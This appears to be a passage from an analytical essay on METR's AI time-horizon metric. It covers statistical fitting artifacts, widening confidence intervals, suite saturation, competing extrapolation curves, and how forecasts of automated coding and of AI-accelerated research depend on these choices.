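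A test of GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning shows how much a horizon estimate can depend on long tasks missing from the suite. The model scored at least 98% on ten of the 31 short-answer benchmarks, and its fitted horizon was 2.5 hours, with an interval from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of two to 96 hours and assumed the model would fail them all. The horizon fell to 19 minutes, with an interval from eight minutes to one hour. The narrower interval comes entirely from the assumed failures on tasks that nobody ran.

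### Why better results can lower the horizon

When a model fails few long tasks, its failures on very short ones have a surprisingly large effect on the fit. In METR's March 2026 review of its modelling assumptions, Alexander Barry replaced every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. Although the altered results were strictly better, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

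The cause is the way logistic regression penalizes unexpected results. It finds the curve that makes the recorded results most probable, and the penalty for each result is the negative logarithm of the probability the curve assigned to it. The penalty for a failure is 0.69 if the curve predicted a 50% chance of success, and 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%, so one failure on a trivial task counts as much as ten failures on tasks at the horizon. Opus 4.6 failed about 2% of the time on tasks under four minutes. Those failures make the fitted curve shallower, because a curve that predicts a few more failures on easy tasks receives a smaller penalty for them.

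METR's horizons at both success rates are enough to reconstruct the two curves approximately, giving a β of about 0.6 for the real results and a little over 0.9 for the altered ones.

| Task length | Predicted success, real results | Predicted success, altered results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 10 minutes | 93% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 88% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 25% |

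Barry changed no data for tasks longer than 15 minutes, but the fitted curve became steeper, which raised the predicted success rate for one-hour tasks by seven percentage points. A logistic fit must also match the total number of successes, after weighting, so the extra successes predicted on one-hour tasks are offset by lower predictions for the longest tasks. The old and new curves cross between five and six hours, at a success rate of around 62%. The steeper curve is higher for shorter tasks and lower for longer ones, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length than the old curve.

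The altered curve also seems to fit the middle of the range better. Opus 4.6 succeeded 94% of the time on tasks between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours, while the curve for the real results predicts about 87% for a half-hour task. But nine hours is not the model's true horizon either, because the short failures did happen. They are good evidence of how often the model fails easy tasks, but poor evidence of whether it can do a 12-hour task. Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially in this test, because weaker models fail enough long tasks to constrain the curve at that end.

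### The regularization mistake

A programming choice had been making every curve too shallow. Until March 3, 2026, METR's software did not look for the most probable values of h and β. It maximized

C × (log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. The second term is a penalty that grows with the slope, so the software preferred flatter curves than the data supported. METR has since raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

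The effect on a model depended on where its horizon lay in the suite. A strong model passes most tasks, so its curve pivots at a success rate above 50%, as in Barry's test, and flattening the curve lengthens the 50% horizon. For a weak model, which fails most tasks, the pivot is below 50% and flattening shortens the horizon. Horizons changed less for models in between, and the correction generally raised 80% horizons.

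In an interview with Lee, METR's Joel Becker recalled an estimate for Opus 4.6 of about 14 and a half hours, apparently the figure from before the correction. The corrected estimate of 11 hours 59 minutes is 17% lower, a difference of about one month of progress at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling. The remaining uncertainty is much larger. Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to something like eight or 20 hours, which are 1.3 doublings apart, or almost five months of progress.

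### Other curves through the same results

Barry tried about ten alternatives to the logistic curve. Some keep its form but limit the influence of failures on easy tasks. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even a trivial task has a small chance of failure. Barry took the idea from research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail at trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. Another minimizes the squared difference between predicted and actual success rates, so no single result can add more than 1 to the total error.

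Other methods don't use a logistic curve. One uses a Cauchy curve, which approaches 100% and 0% much more slowly than the logistic curve does. The simplest method assumes no formula and takes the average success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

For recent models, reasonable alternative methods lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The table gives approximate results for Opus 4.6 under four of the methods, worked back from the noise-corrected figures in METR's review.

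| Method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Separate slope for each model (METR's standard) | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| The same, with a 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes |
| Weibull curve | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes |
| One slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes |

Barry compared how well the methods predict results on task families left out of the fit. The version with one slope for all models did best on both measures of error. Barry had first tried pulling each model's slope toward the average, and the stronger the pull, the better the predictions. These results agree with Nguyen and Fithian's, where the common slope came out ahead on 11 of 12 measures.

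This is a good reason to take the 8.4-hour figure seriously. A slope estimated from one model's results depends heavily on chance, while a common slope also draws on weaker models, whose failures on long tasks show how quickly success declines. But the method assumes that success declines at the same rate for the newest models. If their success falls less with each doubling of task length, the common slope underestimates their horizons. The test also can't check predictions beyond 30 hours, because the left-out families contain no tasks that long. Several other methods, including the standard one, predicted almost as well.

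LOESS, one of the alternatives to using a formula, fits short straight lines to tasks of similar length. When Barry added random noise to the human times, some of the LOESS curves for Opus 4.6 never fell to 50%, so they gave no 50% horizon. The 12-hour horizon therefore depends partly on the assumption that success must keep falling as tasks get longer.

### How the intervals widened

The published intervals show the same loss of information. The figures for Opus 4.6 include the March correction, and the others predate it.

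| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1.1 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | TH1.1 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

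The two rows for Opus 4.5 show that adding long tasks can narrow the interval. METR more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more between the two suites, and the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The improvement was useful for only a few weeks. TH1.1 came out at the end of January 2026, and Opus 4.6 appeared on the chart on February 20 with a wider interval than Opus 4.5 had on the old suite.

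The interval widens almost entirely at the top. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is 2.3 times the lower end of its interval, not much more than the 1.9 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because Opus 4.6's many successes rule out a short horizon. Only failures on long tasks can rule out a long horizon, and Opus 4.6 has few of them. Each round of the bootstrap randomly leaves out about 37% of the task families. When those families include most of the tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, the curve hardly falls over the suite's range of task lengths and crosses 50% far beyond it. The interval can therefore reach 66 hours even though the longest task takes no more than 30.

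The interval also doesn't account for the choice of curve. Every round used to compute it fits a logistic curve with a separate slope for each model, so the difference between 12 and 8.4 hours is additional uncertainty. Barry notes that most of the reasonable alternatives still give estimates inside the interval, but this is a weak test because the interval is so wide.

### The 16-hour limit and the new suite

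On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart, along with a notice that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". The longest tasks in TH1.1 are less than twice that long, so the suite has very few tasks longer than the horizon of a model at that limit.

The notice means that the suite can't distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 60. It doesn't cast doubt on whether a model above the limit is better than one at ten hours. Readers can still treat a result above the limit as evidence that a model is strong, but they can't use it to calculate a doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian note that the TH1.1 chart ended with Mythos. By August, METR had not published horizons for several later or competing models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, though it attributes gaps in its coverage to limited capacity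 and does not mention saturation as a reason.

TH2, the November 2026 suite, can measure longer horizons than TH1.1. Faisal reports a horizon of about 40 hours, or one work week, for GPT-6 Astra, which is 2.5 times the old limit of 16 hours, or 1.3 doublings above it. The warning about that limit applied only to TH1.1, but measuring a 40-hour horizon still requires a good number of tasks well over 40 hours long. Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix on time-horizon diagnostics in their update.

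Lee suggested in April that METR would ideally add tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours, which would extend the benchmark's life by at least a couple of years. That estimate was optimistic, because at 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon of 40 hours reaches 160 in a little over seven months, and the suite would become unreliable before then. A single timed attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's lowest rate, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to attempt one.

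Cotra also argues that tasks this long can often be divided. A one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to split among several people, but a month-long software project usually breaks into pieces that people can do in parallel. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, and by the same reasoning many month-long projects are partly collections of shorter tasks. Evaluators who look for indivisible 200-hour tasks may find mostly unusual ones, such as hard mathematical problems. A suite of those would measure something different from what the shorter tasks measure.

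### Why 99% horizons are out of reach

At very high success rates, estimates are limited by a shortage of short tasks rather than long ones. Thomas Kwa's January 2026 note for METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, while TH1.1 has 228 tasks in total.

Showing that a model fails less than once in a hundred tasks takes about 300 independent tasks without a failure. A model with a true success rate of exactly 99% passes n independent tasks without a failure with probability 0.99^n. This is 74% for 30 tasks, so a perfect score on 30 tasks is weak evidence that the true failure rate is below 1%. For 300 tasks it is 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Running the same 30 tasks ten times each would not help much, because a model that passes a task once usually passes it again. The tasks also have to be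 varied and realistic, because otherwise the suite may lack the kind of task that the model would fail in actual use.

The tasks must also be almost free of errors. If 2% of them are broken or have a wrong answer key, even a perfect model scores 98%, so no model reaches 99% at any task length and every 99% horizon comes out as zero. An error rate of 6.5%, like MMLU's, would make even a 95% horizon impossible.

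The logistic formula still produces a 99% horizon, but the estimate is too unreliable to use. For Opus 4.6, the curve fitted to the real results gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, while the curve fitted to Barry's altered results gives about four minutes. A few failures on easy tasks change the estimate by a factor of more than ten, and some of those failures may be due to faults in the tasks. METR expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%, but no existing suite can test this.

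### Claims that progress sped up in 2026

Much of the impression of a new acceleration came from Opus 4.6. Lee notes that its estimated time horizon of 12 hours was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. But he concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact. The choice of curve alone could produce one.

Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later. At TH1.1's doubling time of 131 days, steady growth would have taken the horizon to about 7.5 hours. The standard curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, far above that, while the common slope gives 8.4 hours, only slightly above it. The common slope would probably also lower the estimate for Opus 4.5 a little, which would make the increase between the two models somewhat larger. But a single estimate this close to the longest tasks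 in the suite can't establish that the growth rate has changed.

Cotra also doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, but she argues that progress was still fast. She cites the 14 long tasks that Opus 4.6 could solve at least sometimes, and very precisely specified projects outside the suite, such as a C compiler, that would take people weeks or months. Neither kind of evidence depends on a fitted curve. Both support the view that the model was stronger than forecasters expected, but they don't provide a doubling time, and the outside projects are selected successes.

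Comparing models released before and after the uncertain months is more informative. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours on TH1.1, well within that suite's range. GPT-6 Astra, released within the following year, has a horizon of about 40 hours on TH2. That is 2.9 doublings in at most twelve months, or one every 4.1 months or less. If the two suites differed in level by 55%, as TH1 and TH1.1 did for GPT-5, a full year's growth would imply a doubling time between 3.4 and 5.3 months. The horizon therefore grew faster in 2026 than the long-run trend, which has a doubling time of seven months. Whether it grew faster than in 2024 and 2025 remains unclear, because that range includes the doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, that METR measured for the period since 2023.

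Evidence of a further speed-up has to come from other sources. METR's assessment of Anthropic found that the pace had roughly doubled. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, which excludes a constant pace. But outsiders can check little of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

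## Extending the curve into the future

Forecasters use the time-horizon trend to estimate when AI models will complete tasks of some greater length H, such as a month of human work. If the best current horizon is h₀ and the doubling time is D, extending the straight line gives

waiting time = D × log₂(H/h₀)

The forecast depends on five premises. The first two are that METR has measured the past slope correctly and that the forecaster has fitted the line to the right years. The third is that growth keeps the same shape, and the fourth is that longer tasks are the same kind of task as those METR has tested. The fifth is that a given horizon implies what the forecaster uses it to predict, for example that a company could hand month-long projects to an AI with a one-month horizon.

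### Errors in the slope and in the starting point

An error in h₀ shifts every forecast date by the same amount, while the shift from an error in the doubling time, D, grows with each doubling still to come. The 2.3-fold error in ErnestScribbler's stress test shifts the date by 1.2 doubling times, however distant the target. A 10% error in D, which is larger than any variant of that reanalysis produced, shifts the date by only half a doubling time when the target is five doublings away. The shift reaches 1.2 doubling times when the target is twelve doublings away, which from a starting point of 40 hours is about 80 years of human work.

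Errors in the human times therefore affect a forecast about month-long tasks mainly by shifting its starting level. But the choice of years can change the doubling time by far more than 10%.

### Which years to fit

The table below uses the three doubling times METR found on TH1.1. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, so a working month of 167 hours was five doublings away. The last column starts instead from the 40 hours Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra.

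| Years fitted | Doubling time | One month, starting from Opus 4.5 | Predicted horizon, November 2026 | One month, starting from 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 | 19 hours | December 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 | 36 hours | August 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 | 89 hours | May 2027 |

A forecaster in late 2025 could have defended any of the three dates in the third column, which span 17 months. The measurement of about 40 hours is closest to the middle path. If TH2 and TH1.1 differ in level by 55%, as TH1 and TH1.1 did for GPT-5, the comparable figure would be between 26 and 62 hours, a range that still excludes the other two paths. The usual factor-of-two uncertainty in a single model's horizon would give a wider range that nearly reaches both.

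With only two doublings left, the choice of years moves the one-month date by seven months instead of 17. The choice still matters as much for longer targets. A working year of 2,000 hours is 5.6 doublings from 40 hours, so the trend reaches it in April 2028 with the fastest slope and in November 2029 with the slowest.

The case for the long window is that it includes many models and several changes in how companies train them, so no single model or method dominates. But its earliest measurements are very rough. Thomas Kwa argues in a January 2026 note for METR that it makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, but it does make some. If we draw a straight line from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, the doubling time is 163 days with half a second and 196 days with three seconds, though a line fitted to all the models would change less.

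A shorter window makes sense if something has changed permanently, such as the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering. But it contains fewer models, and the newest have the least certain horizons. The estimate for the window since 2023 has at least been stable. Malo, Yu and Qiu calculated a doubling time of 129 days for that window in *The Customer Is the Builder* (October 2026), almost the same as METR's figure from January.

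No statistical test on past data can establish whether the recent faster pace or the older one will continue, because the same data fit explanations that imply different futures. If growth sped up because companies raised their spending on reinforcement learning from a small share of training to a large one, it might return to the older pace, since they can do that only once. If it sped up because AI models helped with AI research, it might speed up further.

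### Four curves through the same data

A straight line is also only one possible shape for the trend on METR's chart. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss used the TH1.1 data to fit four models of how ability grows over time. The linear model has a constant doubling time, and the quadratic model has one that keeps shrinking. A power law can bend either way, and in this fit it bent upward. The saturating model rises and then levels off.

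All four fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about six points, and their Brier scores were nearly identical. But their average dates for reaching a given 50% horizon differ widely, especially for a horizon of 125 years, which Moss uses as a possible requirement for automating software engineering.

| Shape | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
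|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The intervals are too narrow, as Moss acknowledges, because the analysis treats every human task time as exact. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but the prior assumptions alone determined that date.

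Moss's linear forecast reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028, a year later than the 131-day path in the earlier table, although its doubling time is also about 131 days (4.3 months). The two probably define "month" differently. If Moss's month were 167 working hours, counting back from September 2028 at that pace would give a horizon of about 40 minutes in November 2025, which is far too short, whereas a month of 730 clock hours gives a plausible three hours or so. Using a 167-hour month would make Moss's linear date nine months earlier, about December 2027. Before comparing two forecasts of "month-long tasks", readers should check how many hours a month has in each.

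On the same reading, Moss's linear curve gives about 21 hours for November 2026. A quadratic curve through Moss's two dates and a horizon of three to five hours in late 2025 gives 39 to 47 hours. The reported 40 hours seems to support the quadratic, but a 55% difference in level between the suites would lower it to 26 hours, close to the linear curve.

In a reply to Moss, Kwa pointed out that METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the four shapes would probably fit the earlier trend badly. He guessed that the linear curve and a power law with a slight upward bend would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted all four to the combined data. The scores moved even closer together, to within about three points, so the longer record did not narrow the choice as Kwa expected. The combined data also showed a kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 that no single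 smooth curve fits well. Moss wanted to try two straight lines joined at a break, but did not fit this model to the full data because the fits take so long. With such a model, the forecaster would again have to decide whether the second line continues.

The long record is more useful for ruling out extreme curve shapes. METR compared three curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than either a linear curve, in which the horizon grows by a fixed number of minutes each year, or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects a logistic curve, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. However, the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it also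 means that the data cannot rule out the existence of a ceiling.

### One parameter that moves a date by 22 years

There is a theoretical argument that time horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially. An AI that could do everything people can do would have no task length at which it began to fail, so its time horizon would be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. The argument doesn't establish when growth should start to outpace an exponential, or how sharply.

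The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group has to choose a value for the model's Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. According to Kwa's note, changing this parameter alone can move the forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on its value.

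A simplified version in calendar time shows why the data help so little. Suppose the next doubling, from 40 to 80 hours, takes 3.6 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before it, the same time, or 10% more.

| Each doubling takes | Time for 3 doublings (320 hours) | Time for 12 doublings (about 80 years of work) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | 9.8 months | 26 months |
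| the same time | 10.8 months | 43 months |
| 10% more time | 11.9 months | 77 months |

After three doublings, the fastest and slowest paths are two months apart, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's horizon. After twelve doublings, they are more than four years apart. On the fastest path, the horizon reaches any given length within 36 months, because each doubling takes less time than the one before and the intervals add up to a finite total.

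Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe "huge weaknesses" in basing their forecasts on time horizons. Besides the disagreement about the curve's shape, they do not know which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

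waiting time = D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is the current uplift, U is the uplift of an automated coder, and D is the doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo's median values are u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5 months, which put the automated coder 21 months away, in May 2028.

This avoids the question of what a horizon of several years would mean, but the present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found values between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4. With the other two values unchanged, the automated coder is 33 months away at an uplift of 1.2 and 13 months away at an uplift of 4. Lifland and colleagues find it encouraging that uplift, company revenue and time horizons all lead to similar dates, but the agreement is weaker evidence because the same three people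 chose the inputs for all of them.

### How earlier forecasts have done

In the note, Kwa stands by two results of the first paper, a long-run doubling time of six to seven months and a one-month horizon in 2030. Kwa also writes that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper. That is a doubling about every 3.5 months. If horizons had doubled every seven months, they would have grown only 2.4 times.

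A backtest applies a forecasting method to the data available at some past date and compares the predictions with what happened next. METR's first paper contains two slopes that we can test, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in February 2025:

| | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, doubling every 7 months | 2.0 hours | 6.6 hours |
| Predicted, doubling every 143 days | 3.1 hours | 18 hours |
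| Measured | 4.8 hours (TH1) | about 40 hours (TH2) |

The slope fitted to 2024 models alone, in which Kwa and colleagues had little confidence, was more accurate on both dates but still too slow. By November 2026, the best horizon was six times as long as the seven-month trend predicted, a level the trend would have reached 18 months later. A difference in level between the task suites could explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it. The trend was wrong mainly in its slope, and 2030 now looks several years too late for a one-month horizon on METR's kind of task.

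Predictions of faster growth have not always been right. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt looked back on arguments for very rapid progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, almost two doublings short. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 became the first model on the chart with a horizon of eight hours or more.

Cotra made one error of each kind in her forecasts for 2026. On January 14, she expected the best year-end horizon to be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She reasoned that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours, and added a few hours in case the recent trend was faster. Less than two months later, after Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, she guessed that the year-end horizon would exceed 100 hours on the kinds of software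 tasks in METR's suite, if anyone could measure it.

With a few weeks of the year left, the reported 40 hours is at the edge of her January range and well short of her March guess. The January median implied growth that was too slow, with a doubling time of about 5.8 months from Opus 4.5's five hours. The March guess implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, almost exactly the pace in METR's latest results, but it started too high, at Opus 4.6's 12 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, 12 hours in early February grows to about 75 hours by November 20, while the noise-corrected estimate for Opus 4.6, 7 hours 38 minutes, grows to about 47.

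In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cut its estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland), partly because TH1.1 showed a faster trend than TH1. That difference comes mostly from revised tasks. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this change alone makes his forecast more than six months earlier. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

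The group also grades *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. In August it judged that events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Naam's assessment is much harsher. He compares the scenario's 80% horizons with those on real research work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the real-work horizons 111 and 114 times shorter. Both assessments can be right if progress has been fast on benchmarks and many other indicators, but the work researchers hand over to AI remains much harder for it.

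In November the group's own model proved wrong in the other direction, underestimating how much AI speeds up progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's assessment of Anthropic that progress there is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given that outcome a probability below 4%. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027.

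One method in the update keeps only the simulated futures that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, which gives a median of February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 makes the median later, because growth between the two months is then slower than in most futures that meet only the first condition. The forecast is therefore very sensitive to one or two estimates of the recent past, and METR's range for the speed-up is wide. None of the simple extrapolations in the update relies on time horizons.

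### What a month-long task would be

Extending the curve to a month or a year also assumes that tasks of that length exist and resemble the shorter ones. Every task in METR's original suites is self-contained, while most projects that last for months involve other people. Kwa says a three-year horizon could mean that the AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project without feedback. He sees no right answer because METR's suites had no tasks with repeated human interaction.

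Suppose an engineer spends a month building a billing system. In the first week she asks the finance team how refunds work, and in the third her manager drops a feature. An evaluator could put this information in the instructions, simulate the colleagues with another AI model, or leave the AI to guess. The task takes a human a month in each case, but its difficulty for the AI varies greatly. Putting everything in the instructions would probably produce the longest time horizons.

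How evaluators choose tasks adds to the problem. Kwa writes that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models cannot yet do but may manage within one or two years. He accepts that this could introduce selection bias. A suite extended this way will contain the month-long tasks that seem within reach of AI, and models could have a much shorter time horizon on other month-long tasks.

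If projects of several months are mostly collections of shorter tasks, as Cotra suspects, AI agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on a project of any size. Some agents would manage the project by dividing up the work and keeping records, while others would do the individual tasks. Teams of AI agents would then be able to run such projects long before the time-horizon curve reached one year.

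She thinks this probably won't work completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole, and written tickets do not capture that understanding. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs it might itself be a two-month task. But agents are cheap enough to run, and persistent enough, to document far more than human teams do, so the approach may work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

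One of Cotra's colleagues at METR proposes measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. If ten engineers can finish a 1,000-hour project in 160 working hours, the project would count as a 160-hour task, 2.6 doublings shorter than on METR's scale. Forecasters would learn more about how far work can be split up from a trend in team time, but it would be a new trend, so they could not simply extend the existing curve into it.

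### From a horizon to automated work

Many forecasts are about jobs or the speed of research. METR's tasks are cleaner and need less background knowledge than most jobs, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day of any employee's work. In follow-up work, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole instead of by automatic tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual work tasks at Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it sets for an employee.

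Even when a task falls within a model's horizon, delegating it may save little time. Take a four-hour task for which a person needs half an hour to write instructions and an hour to check the result, and assume that the check catches every failure. If the AI fails, the person does the task alone. The expected human time is 1.5 hours plus the chance of failure times four hours. With β equal to 1, this gives:

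| 50% horizon | Success on a four-hour task | Expected human time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 50% | 3.5 hours | 1.1 times |
| 8 hours | 67% | 2.8 hours | 1.4 times |
| 16 hours | 80% | 2.3 hours | 1.7 times |
| Unlimited | 100% | 1.5 hours | 2.7 times |

Two doublings of the horizon raise the speed-up from 1.1 to 1.7, and no horizon can raise it above 2.7 unless instructing and checking become faster. They may become slower instead. Kwa expects that an AI that needs help half as often will fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take more human work. If checking took two hours instead of one, the speed-up with a 16-hour horizon would fall to 1.2. For work where mistakes are costly and hard to spot, he thinks automation may need a success rate of 98% or more to be worthwhile.

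Kwa says that converting horizons into a research speed-up would require measuring how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand on tasks of each length, with models of each horizon. That would take screen recordings or detailed logs from coding tools.

Faster researchers do not speed up AI progress by the same factor either. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the speedup in research labor by working backward from METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are improving about twice as fast as before. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms benefit from AI assistance, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to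 speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner when researchers work faster, which raises Cotra's estimate to about tenfold.

The square comes from assuming equal importance. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, labor must speed up about six times with equal weights, 3.7 times if labor has a weight of 70%, and 21 times if it has a weight of 30%. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which agrees with Cotra's estimate, but people may overestimate how much AI helps them. An earlier randomized trial, which Malo and colleagues cite, found that early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced developers down on code they knew well.

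Economic effects are even harder to infer from the curve. Malo and colleagues ask whether organizations that can now build software with AI agents have stopped buying it. In a survey, 32% of respondents said their organization had forgone at least one purchase because it could build what it needed. Yet purchased software's share of US investment rose, and so did installations of the commercial products the researchers tracked. The researchers also extend METR's curve, but call the result "an extrapolation, not a forecast of customer switching".
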